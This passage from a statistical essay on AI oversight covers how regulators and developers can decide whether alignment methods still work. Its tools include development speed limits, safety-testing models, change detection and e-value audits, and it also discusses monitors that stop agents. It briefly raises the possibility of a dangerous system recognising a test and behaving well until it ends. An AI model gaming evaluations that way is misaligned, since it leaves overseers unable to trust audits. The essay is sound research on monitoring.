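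No other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than run development itself, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that. Under the speed limit, the developer's private knowledge can only improve on that outcome. A developer that goes more slowly than the cap must have seen something worrying or want to keep its options open. Since the developer is less cautious than the regulator, anything that makes it slow down would have made the regulator slow down too.

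They also proved that, if development happens in a finite number of levels, then among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a regulator who knew a lot about how developers learn might do better on average with some other rule. Calculating the cap also requires a prior, estimates of the losses and a view about how evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

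In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They may be right, but their earlier paper warned about the first reason, since a developer can pass through many stages without disaster before one occurs.

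### Launching, or working on and testing again

Bostrom's model of safety testing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separates two effects of safety work, making a system safer and showing how safe it is. The model begins once developers have a system capable enough to launch as superintelligence. The probability that launching it would cause a catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Nobody knows which, and all seven are equally likely, so the average risk is 50 percent.

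The developer can test the system, and the probability of failing each test equals the system's true risk, so a system with an 80 percent risk fails 80 percent of the time. After each test, the developer updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule. The developer multiplies each one by the chance that a system with that level of risk would get the observed result, then rescales them to add up to 100 percent.

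If we ignore any safety progress between tests, the results are as follows.

| True risk | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 28.3% | 34.8% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 1.4% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
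| 99% | 14.3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 28.3% |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **19.6%** | **12.2%** | **80.4%** |

The first pass lowers the average risk by 30 percentage points and the second by only 7. After ten passes in a row, the average risk would still be nearly 4 percent. The early passes mostly rule out the terrible systems, and after that the developer expects a pass anyway. Even after two passes, there is about a 10 percent chance that the true risk is 50 percent or more. Bostrom made the same point about his tests, which separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

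In Bostrom's model, one pass and one failure cancel out and bring the average back to 50 percent, whereas in the audit example it took nineteen clean audits to cancel one failure. A pass is more reassuring the more often a dangerous system would fail, and the dangerous systems in Bostrom's model fail very often. They cannot, for instance, recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

Meanwhile, safety work reduces the risk, very quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A new test takes place each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. If the risk falls by a fifth between two passes, the average risk after the second pass is about 11 percent instead of 12.

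About every eighteen days, the developer chooses whether to launch the system or keep working. Bostrom found the best policy by working backward, as in the Bellman equation, using his life-expectancy calculations to value each possible launch. He compared this policy with the best fixed pause for a developer who starts with the same seven possibilities but never tests.

The best policy was usually to delay briefly, launching early if the system kept passing tests and waiting longer if it kept failing. If the system was not very dangerous to begin with, launch typically came within a year or two. Testing always improved the expected result, in some scenarios by allowing an earlier launch and in others by lowering the risk at launch. The improvement was small in percentage terms, largely, Bostrom thought, because he had assumed that tests were infrequent and insensitive. He added that testing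 is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

Wald's test can end by accepting either hypothesis, but in Bostrom's model the only way to stop is to launch. After a failed test, the developer does more work and tests again, and never concludes that the methods don't work, however many tests fail.

This follows from the assumption that safety work reduces risk at the same known rate in all seven kinds of system, although they differ in how dangerous they are at first. If the developer waits long enough, any system becomes safe enough to launch. The model doesn't include H1 as a possibility. It is useful for a developer who trusts its safety research and wants to know when it has done enough, but a developer who doubts that the research works at all needs a model in which that is uncertain.

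### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can keep two promises. The first is that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The main unknown is how productive safety research is.

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, so with the permitted delay it may take 30. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's central estimate of productivity, and with all of the developer's computing power devoted to safety, each halving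 takes 2.9 months. The total is

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

At the central estimate of its productivity, safety research would take 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. If it were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises. The minimum productivity that allows both is 17.2/30, or 57 percent of the central estimate. A regulator who cannot rule out a productivity below that has to give up one of the promises, find better safety methods or make the final model less dangerous.

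The real requirement is somewhat higher, because the developer also has to spend computing power on making progress. Gan shows that 69 percent is enough if the developer spends the first twelve months entirely on safety research and then follows the full-speed schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so the delayed schedule takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

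The 8 percent chance of catastrophe given earlier is for this plan at 69 percent productivity. At the central estimate of productivity, the chance is 2 percent. At full speed it is 75 percent, a figure Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The same example supposes that the chance would fall to 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that regime as a twelve-month pause and got the central estimate by calculating how productive safety research would have to be to produce the reduction. The 8 percent therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's two judgments of risk and on Gan's treatment of the regime as a pause.

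Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger from others. A forecasting group gives a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. With these lower starting estimates, the 57 and 69 percent figures stay the same only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would need less from safety research.

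The ceiling is also weaker than it may sound. It allows almost a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month, and a developer that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing one. The plan is much safer than that only because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. Gan distinguishes the danger of taking a step to a stronger model from the danger of operating a given model for another month. Slower development takes the same steps over more months, which adds to the second danger. In the scenario, a rule that cuts capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points when safety research is useless. Even then, a complete pause at the very start lowers the chance by about 5 points, because the early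 model is not very dangerous and the developer comes back with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous later stages. That benefit would shrink or vanish if moving through those stages faster were also dangerous.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. A month's pause reduces the risk only if what researchers learn in that month removes more future danger than the current model creates during it. In Gan's main eighteen-month scenario, pausing helps most at the start, when almost all the danger lies ahead, and increases the risk after about sixteen months. A year's pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom advised pausing only once the finished system exists, when he expected safety research to go fastest.

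Gan found that the best time to pause is still the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of what researchers learn early on also stops being useful for later models, the best time moves to the ninth month, and pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent.

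## Detecting that an assumption has stopped being true

Wald's test assumes that the same hypothesis has been true since the first audit, so a planner who settles on the optimistic assumption after 53 clean audits has no reason to order a 54th. But alignment methods might work on today's models and fail on the ones developers build in five years. Clean audits of today's models would look the same whether or not the methods fail later.

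H0 would then have been false all along, because it is a claim about advanced AI. The claim that stops being true is the narrower one that the methods work on the models of the day. Suppose audits fail 2 percent of the time while the narrower claim is true and 10 percent of the time afterwards. The change point is the moment when the failure rate jumps. It may never come, and the planner has to infer it from the audits.

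### How a good record gets in the way

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that people who want to detect a change quickly tend to become "trigger-happy", while people who try too hard to avoid false alarms notice real changes late. Alpha is not much use for describing this trade-off, because anyone who watches for long enough will see a run of failures by chance, so every rule that can detect a change will eventually raise a false alarm. Statisticians instead measure the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average delay in detecting a real change.

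The oldest method, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s and 1930s, uses only the latest observation. With pass-or-fail audits, the planner raises the alarm at every failure. False alarms then come every 50 audits on average, and the planner detects a real change after about 10. A planner who wants fewer false alarms has to use earlier audits as well.

The running total from Wald's test gives old audits as much weight as new ones, so a long clean record delays detection of a change. Each clean audit lowers the total by 0.085, so 200 of them take it down to −17. After the change, the total rises by an average of 0.084 per audit. It takes about 202 audits to return to zero and another 82 to reach an alarm level of 6.9, or 284 in all. At one audit a month, the planner would notice the change almost 24 years after it happened. A more typical record, with four failures in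 the 200 audits, would still mean a delay of about 203 audits.

Bayesian planners who ignore the possibility of change have the same problem. If they start with a 20 percent probability for H1, 200 clean audits lower it to about one in a hundred million. They would then need twelve failed audits in a row to bring it back above 50 percent. Their arithmetic is correct, but they treat audits of old models as evidence about new ones. A developer that dismisses two bad audits of its newest model because of its long safety record makes the same mistake, and a longer record can prolong it.

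### Page's rule

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed a remedy for use in industrial inspection. His cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total but never lets it fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + log likelihood ratio of the latest observation)

The planner raises the alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level h. In the audit example, the sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it. A failure raises it to 1.61, and nineteen clean audits bring it back to zero, after which further clean audits have no effect. With h at 6.9, the planner raises the alarm if, for example, five audits out of 18 fail, or six out of 38.

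Resetting the sum to zero is equivalent to starting a new Wald test at every audit, each with only an upper boundary, and raising the alarm when any of them crosses it. If nothing has changed, each test has at most an e⁻ʰ chance of ever crossing. Gary Lorden proved that false alarms must then be at least eʰ audits apart on average, which is about 1,000 audits when h is 6.9. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) approximates the delay in detecting a change as h divided by the average upward step after the change. Here that is 6.9/0.084, or about 82 audits.

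Both figures are pessimistic in the audit example, as the exact averages show.

| h | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm | Exact average | Approximate delay | Exact average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10 audits | 290 | 27 | 24 |
| 3.5 | 33 audits | 1,100 | 42 | 38 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 audits | 34,000 | 82 | 78 |

The guarantee is loose mainly because tests that start at neighbouring audits tend to cross the threshold together, but the calculation behind it counts each crossing as a separate false alarm. Overshoot accounts for less of the gap. A planner who wants about 1,000 audits between false alarms can set h at 3.5 and halve the delay.

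Allowing only one false alarm per thousand audits is probably still too strict when audits are monthly. A thousand monthly audits take 83 years, and a planner who insists on so few false alarms will take more than three years to notice that the methods have stopped working. Setting the alarm threshold h to 2.3 gives a false alarm about every 24 years and cuts the delay to two years, which looks like a better trade-off for a single developer. A regulator watching a hundred developers this way would get a false alarm roughly every three months, so it would need a higher threshold or a cheap way to follow up alarms.

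### How good the rule is

No rule gives the shortest delay for every possible date of change, so in 1971 Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case. This is the rule's longest average delay in detecting the change, across every date on which the change could come and every series of results that could precede it. The best rule has the shortest worst-case delay among rules with the same minimum average time to a false alarm. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986) that CUSUM is exactly optimal, however often the planner tolerates false alarms.

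CUSUM does well on this criterion because its sum cannot fall below zero. The delay is longest when the change happens while the sum is at zero, and the planner then faces the same delay as if the change had happened at the first audit. A running total without resets has no such limit, because a longer clean record always makes the delay longer.

The proof assumes independent observations and known failure rates before and after the change, much as the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem does. Lorden's criterion is also rather pessimistic, because it judges a method by its worst-case delay. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has a shorter average delay than CUSUM if the change is likely to come late, but a longer one for early changes.

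### If planners can guess how often changes come

Albert Shiryaev solved a Bayesian version of the problem in 1963. It assumes that the change has the same probability, ρ, of arriving before each observation. After each audit, the planner updates p, the probability that the change has already happened. The planner first raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for a change since the last audit, and then applies Bayes' rule to the new result. Shiryaev proved that the planner should raise the alarm when this probability reaches a fixed threshold. A threshold of 90 percent keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10 percent, and no other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

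Suppose ρ is 1 percent per audit. After a long run of clean audits, the probability that the methods have stopped working settles at about 11 percent. One failed audit raises it to 41 percent, a second in a row to 78 percent and a third to 95 percent. Planners who ruled out any change would need twelve failed audits in a row to pass 50 percent.

The probability that the assumption is false never settles below 11 percent, however many clean audits there are, because each audit offsets only the chance that something has changed since the last one. If keeping a false assumption is 50 times as bad as dropping a true one, relying on it is justified only when that probability is below 2 percent, which these planners could never reach without better or more frequent evidence. Ten times as many independent audits over the same period would bring the probability down to about 1 percent.

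Nobody knows ρ for alignment methods. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*, study what to do when the prior is only partly known. But estimating the prior requires past cases, and nobody has yet seen a series of alignment methods work and then fail on advanced AI. Planners could at least check whether their decision would be the same for several plausible values of ρ.

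A planner who is fairly confident that an assumption still holds can reasonably audit less often, but shouldn't stop. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of Shiryaev's rule with a second, lower threshold. The planner skips observations while the probability that a change has occurred is below this threshold. That probability rises over time even without observations, and the planner starts observing again when it reaches the threshold. In an example with normally distributed observations, skipping more than half of the observations before the change lengthened the average detection delay by less than 10 percent.

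### A new risk with each generation

The models above treat an assumption as equally likely to fail on any date. For AI, the riskiest dates are mostly known in advance, because alignment methods are most likely to stop working when a developer trains a more capable model. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists model updates among the events that can put a deployed system into a new regime, and argues that developers may then need to suspend old statistical guarantees and rebuild them.

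Shiryaev's method can treat release dates as the only times when the assumption can fail. Suppose each new generation has a 10 percent chance of breaking the methods, and auditors carry out 20 audits before the next one. If every audit is clean, the probability that the methods have stopped working is about 12 percent just after each release and falls to 2.5 percent before the next. A failed audit raises it to 41 percent if it is the first of a new generation, but to only 12 percent if it is the twentieth, after nineteen clean ones.

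Planners can use this cycle to decide when to rely on the assumption. If relying on a false assumption for a month is ten times as bad as not relying on a true one, they should rely on it whenever the probability that it is false is below 9 percent. They would stop relying on it at each release and resume after four clean audits. Developers could keep using the previous generation for sensitive work until the new one had passed those audits.

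With 20 audits per generation, CUSUM's average delay is more than one generation at h = 2.3 and nearly four at h = 6.9. By then a developer may have built several more capable models using methods that no longer work. More audits of each model would help, as long as they don't all repeat the same test.

### Gradual change

Alignment methods might also get slightly worse with every model. Suppose the failure rate rises evenly from 2 to 10 percent over 200 audits. CUSUM doesn't tend to climb until the rate passes 5 percent, after about 75 audits, when failures start to outweigh clean results. A planner can catch the rise earlier by testing for a lower alternative rate, such as 4 percent instead of 10. But as with Wald's test, a smaller difference takes more audits to detect, unless the planner accepts more false alarms.

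The decline may also have started before auditors measured the baseline. If they measured it on models that already failed 5 percent of the time, a failed audit has a likelihood ratio of only 2 instead of 5. Detecting a later jump to 10 percent then takes about 334 audits at h = 6.9, by the simple approximation, compared with 82.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models' performance in long dialogues began to decline at the first turn, so the experimenters had no earlier period of normal performance to use as a baseline. When they replayed the data with thresholds set for a 5 percent chance of any false alarm, even the best configuration detected fewer than 7 percent of the changes, only slightly better than an alarm that went off at random.

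The experimenters also ran control dialogues without the background decline, so that any decline was one they had scheduled. They developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected 6 of 18 declines within 33 turns in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16, respectively, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed. These results give reason to doubt that an alarm level set on one generation of models will work on the next.

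### Change detection on deployed systems

Detecting that a model has changed is easier than detecting that it has become worse. Companies that sell access to language models sometimes replace one model with another under the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looked for such replacements using prompts that produced more than one answer even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. The study monitored 53 services, taking 50 reference samples at the start and then 3 a day for 23 days.

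Together AI's public log confirmed one of the detected changes. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Even hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. An auditor could use a cheap test like this to learn when earlier audits have stopped applying, but it wouldn't show whether the new model was any less safe.

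How quickly CUSUM detects a change also depends on how accurate its likelihood ratios are. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the point where a language model starts making things up as a change point, and counts how many tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user before the alarm. The theoretical minimum was 1.3 tokens on average. A CUSUM that assumed the model's internal signals followed a simple bell-shaped distribution took 41, largely because that assumption was wrong. Lorden and Moustakides's results don't cover this kind of error, which could also occur in alignment audits because nobody knows their true failure rates.

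Evidence that an assumption has stopped being true can arrive late. A bank, for example, may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks or months afterwards. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated delays of 30 to 180 days using about 590,000 transactions, and used indirect indicators in place of the missing outcomes. The indicators detected every change that altered the transactions' measured features, but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. An AI developer that monitors only users' requests would likewise miss a model that had begun to respond differently to the same requests.

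### When any delay is too long

CUSUM keeps the worst-case delay short, but it needs evidence from after the change, and the planner relies on a false assumption while that evidence comes in. Suppose audits are monthly and each month after the change brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. With the alarm threshold h at 6.9, the chance that catastrophe comes before the alarm is about one half. Lowering h to 2.3 reduces that chance to 20 percent. Even raising the alarm at the first failed audit leaves a 9 percent chance, and it causes a false alarm about every four years.

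If the first sign of failure could be the catastrophe itself, the planner has to act before the assumption stops being true. That can mean having alternatives ready and auditing each new generation of models before it does any work where a failure would be irreversible. The planner also has to compare the threshold with the chance that the next generation will break the methods. If the threshold is 2 percent, a 10 percent chance is already too high before anyone has audited the new model.

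## Repeated looks at the data and hypotheses without exact numbers

Wald's test and Page's rule need a stated failure rate for each hypothesis and a rule fixed before the first audit. Alignment planners usually have neither. Nobody can say that audits would fail exactly 2 percent of the time if present methods were going to work. People also reconsider the optimistic assumption whenever news arrives, such as a published evaluation or a model misbehaving in use. If they judge each batch of news by the usual standard of statistical significance, they will raise far more false alarms than they expect.

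### Looking until something turns up

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if H0 is true. Researchers commonly reject H0 when the p-value is below 5 percent, which gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if they look at the data once, at a time chosen beforehand.

In the 1960s statisticians knew that repeated looks raised this chance, but not by how much. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the increase for several kinds of data in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for comparing two equally good treatments at evenly spaced times.

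| Number of looks at the 5 percent level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The statistician Francis Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. The researcher who led a well-known study on "power posing", and later disavowed its conclusion, recalled testing about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which seemed at the time like a way to save money.

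In the audit example, a planner who recalculates the p-value after every audit will drop the optimistic assumption if either of the first two audits fails, if two of the first 18 fail, or if three of the first 41 fail. If H0 is true, the chance of a false alarm within 100 audits is about 14 percent, nearly three times the 5 percent the planner intended. The chance is lower than in Pocock's table because failures are rare, so the p-value seldom lands just under 5 percent.

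### Strict early, looser later

People who run clinical trials need to look at the data before the trial ends, because patients may be receiving the worse treatment. In a survey that Pocock describes, 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed their results while still under way, but most had no rule for stopping early.

Pocock corrected for this by using the same stricter significance level at every look. With five looks the level is 1.58 percent, and with ten it is about 1 percent. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 34 percent of patients on one combination and 53 percent on the other. The difference passed the ordinary 5 percent test but not the 1.58 percent one, and Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

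Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the significance level should be very strict at first and looser later. A French trial on when to start dialysis in intensive care used their method. Its protocol, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, schedules analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, at levels of 0.15, 1.81 and 4.37 percent. The two extra looks raised the required number of patients only from 546 to 560.

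The early strictness makes sense because results from few patients are unstable. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of two equally effective treatments. They found a significant difference a fifth of the way through, but it had disappeared by the end. They also describe alpha spending, a more flexible method in which investigators decide beforehand how much of alpha to use by each stage but don't have to fix the exact dates of the analyses.

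Planners who rely on the optimistic assumption should hesitate before copying O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries, which make it hardest to stop early, when dropping a false assumption may prevent the most harm. If M is much larger than K, constant levels like Pocock's may be a better choice. All these methods also need a planned end, so that investigators know what share of the evidence they have seen, but evidence about alignment has no planned end.

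### Evidence as winnings in a bet

A test that uses e-values doesn't need a planned end. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if H0 is true. The idea goes back to the 1930s, but the name is only a few years old (Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*).

One can think of it as the payoff from a bet against H0. A planner pays one dollar for a ticket whose payoff depends on the next audit. In the audit example, the ticket could pay $5 if the audit fails and about $0.92 if it is clean. If the failure rate is 2 percent, the average payoff is

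0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1

so the planner cannot expect to make money. If the failure rate is 10 percent, the average payoff is about $1.33. A planner who keeps reinvesting everything and grows rich therefore has good reason to doubt H0.

The payoffs are the likelihood ratios from earlier sections, and the planner's wealth is the likelihood ratio of all the audits so far. Brannath and Fischer (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that if the planner drops H0 when this wealth reaches a fixed level, the procedure is Wald's test without the lower boundary.

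Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if H0 is true, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 1/alpha dollars is at most alpha. His proof supposes that the planner stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/alpha dollars.

1. Choosing when to quit cannot make a fair game profitable, so the planner's average wealth after n audits is still at most 1.
2. Let q be the probability that the planner has reached 1/alpha by then. Wealth is never negative, so its average is at least q × 1/alpha.
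3. Therefore q/alpha ≤ 1, and q ≤ alpha.

This holds however large n is, so it holds for the chance of ever getting there.

With alpha at 10 percent, the planner drops the assumption when one dollar has become ten. Ville's inequality keeps the chance of a false alarm, across all dates together, at or below 10 percent, even if the planner checks the data after every audit, stops when the money runs out, or resumes a year later because of a worrying news story.

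### The audit example without exact rates

Suppose the planner will only say that audits fail at most 2 percent of the time if H0 is true. The $5 ticket still works, because its average payoff rises with the failure rate and reaches $1 only at 2 percent.

The rate may also vary from one audit to the next, as long as the chance of failure, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 2 percent. An auditor can therefore choose the next model or test based on earlier results, which the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem does not allow for. The guarantee still fails if the models share a flaw, because one failure then raises the chance of another above 2 percent.

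The planner doesn't know the failure rate under H1 either, but can split the dollar among bets on several possible rates. A bet on a rate r multiplies its stake by r/0.02 after a failure and by (1 − r)/0.98 after a clean audit. Suppose the planner puts 25 cents on each of four rates and lets each stake grow or shrink separately.

| Rate | Payoff per dollar after a failure | Payoff per dollar after a clean audit |
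|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $0.97 |
| 10% | $5 | $0.92 |
| 20% | $10 | $0.82 |
| 40% | $20 | $0.61 |

If the first audit fails, the total is $9.38, just short of the $10 needed. The next table compares this spread bet with putting the whole dollar on 10 percent.

| Failures so far | Whole dollar on 10%: drop if the latest failure came by audit | Spread bet: drop if the latest failure came by audit |
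|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 32 | 24 |
| 4 | 52 | 42 |

If the true rate is 10 percent, the spread bet takes about 40 audits on average to reach $10, compared with about 34 for the planner who guessed the rate correctly. Not knowing the rate therefore adds only about six audits. If the true rate is 5 percent, the money on 10 percent doesn't tend to grow. The quarter on 5 percent does, but it needs roughly 200 audits to reach $10. If the true rate is 3 percent, none of the four stakes tends to grow. The planner could add a bet on 3 percent, but even a whole dollar on it would need about 1,000 audits to get there.

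Ville's inequality can also be stricter than necessary. If the failure rate is exactly 2 percent, the spread bet has only about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm in the first 62 audits, although the planner was willing to accept 10 percent. Similarly, in a simulation with 100 looks, Patra and Jha's *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found that an ordinary 5 percent test raised a false alarm in 37.6 percent of studies and their e-value method in 2.2 percent. Some of this strictness comes from allowing the planner to continue indefinitely. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a planner who commits to a last date can use a threshold below 1/alpha and still stop before that date, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past it.

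### No verdict in favour of H0

Unlike Wald's test, this one can't end by accepting the optimistic assumption, because a planner who has lost most of the dollar may just have bet badly. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) give the extreme case of a bet that always returns the stake, which never makes money however false H0 is. After 53 clean audits, when Wald's test would have accepted H0, the spread bet is down to about five cents. Most of that comes from the stake on a 5 percent failure rate, which has kept a fifth of its value, so that rate is still quite possible.

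To get evidence for the assumption, the planner must place a second bet, against H1. Suppose that under H1 audits fail at least 10 percent of the time. A $1 ticket that pays $1.09 after a clean audit and $0.20 after a failure is then fair at best. With beta at 1 percent, the planner needs to turn one dollar into a hundred, which takes 55 clean audits in a row. If the minimum failure rate under H1 is 5 percent instead, the planner needs 149. Planners who are vague about how often audits would fail under H1 must therefore wait much longer for reassurance.

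A bolder bet is that no audit will ever fail. Against the hypothesis that at least 10 percent of audits fail, this bet reaches a hundred dollars after only 44 clean audits, but a single failure wipes out the stake, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

### Whether the stopping rule matters

Suppose two auditors each examine thirty models and only the thirtieth fails. The first had planned to examine thirty, while the second had planned to stop at the first failure. Both want to know if they can rule out a failure rate of 10 percent.

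The first auditor's p-value is 18 percent, the chance of at most one failure in thirty audits. The second auditor's is 4.7 percent, the chance of waiting at least thirty audits for a failure. At the 5 percent level, only the second auditor can reject the 10 percent rate, although both saw the same results.

Many statisticians find this absurd, because the second auditor's private intentions had no influence on the models. The likelihood ratio is 0.42 for both auditors, and according to the likelihood principle, data sets with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence. Bayesians mostly agree, because the stopping rule cancels out of the posterior probability.

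Statisticians in the error-rate tradition, which goes back to Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, reply that an alarm means little if the method behind it would often have produced one even with H0 true. Their case is strong when a hypothesis doesn't specify an exact failure rate. Suppose a planner waits for the results, picks whichever failure rate fits them best and calculates the likelihood ratio for that rate against 2 percent. The planner can push this ratio as high as they like by auditing for long enough, even if the true rate is 2 percent.

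The spread bet prevents this because the planner divides the dollar before seeing any results. A Bayesian who gives the four rates equal prior probabilities, and compares them with a rate of exactly 2 percent, gets the same number, so the two sides can use one calculation and interpret it differently. Their calculations differ when H0 covers a range of rates. A Bayesian would then average over that range using a prior, which controls false alarms on average but not necessarily at every rate in the range. Ramdas and colleagues add that a prior expressing someone's real beliefs works with planned repeated looks, but the convenient default priors many researchers use may not.

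A Bayesian would tell a planner to count every audit, ignore why the auditor stopped, and drop the assumption when the posterior probability reaches the threshold that K and M imply. An error-rate statistician would tell the planner to publish the rule first, and to distrust an alarm from anyone who would have kept looking until they found one.

For a planner deciding alone, the Bayesian advice seems better, because alpha alone doesn't give the probability that the assumption is false. But a regulator may have to convince a developer that starts from a very different prior, and both can more easily accept a limit on false alarms that doesn't depend on the prior. Both approaches require developers to publish all their audits, because a likelihood ratio calculated from only the clean ones is wrong.

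### Sequential audits of AI systems

Researchers have begun to use e-values on real AI systems. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), the auditor looks for a failure mode, meaning a group of cases on which the system scores below a required level. The group must make up at least a given share of all cases (5 percent in the experiments). After each result, the auditor can decide which kind of case to try next and whether to continue.

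The method places one bet against the claim that the system has no failure mode and another against the claim that this auditor will eventually find one. Winning the second bet means that the system has passed this particular audit. Before starting, the auditor sets a maximum number of cases to search. The method can fail a system long before reaching that limit, but Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can usefully pass one before then, because an auditor who has found nothing yet may still find something.

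They first tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by simulating a system that had become worse at chemistry. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could reach a verdict after 15 to 25 questions. An auditor that had to learn where to look needed more questions, but it found the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the flawed system. Those verdicts were formally correct, because the system had passed those audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that it had no weaknesses.

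The second test used a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88 percent overall but ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. When the required agreement was set at 83 percent, the learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system is robust everywhere just because a weak auditor found no failures.

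In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) monitor a single AI agent while it works on a task. Another model, the verifier, scores each step, and the method bets against the hypothesis that the agent will finish the task correctly. If the winnings grow large enough, the method stops the agent. They first released the method in December 2025 and tested it with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions.

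Nobody knows the true probabilities of the verifier's scores, so the method estimates the likelihood ratios from past tasks. Ville's inequality doesn't cover estimated ratios, and when the researchers used a threshold based on it, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. E-valuator instead sets its threshold by checking how high the winnings rose on past tasks that ended well.

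The following results are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with false alarms limited to 40 percent.

| Method | Successful attempts wrongly flagged | Failing attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a threshold from past tasks | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A limit of 40 percent is very loose, and tighter limits need more past successes. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 10 percent limit requires at least 49 successful attempts to calibrate the threshold, and a 1 percent limit requires at least 765. Collecting that many is easy for mathematics problems, but nobody can collect 765 cases in which alignment methods are known to have worked on AI far more capable than today's.

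### From a failure rate to alignment

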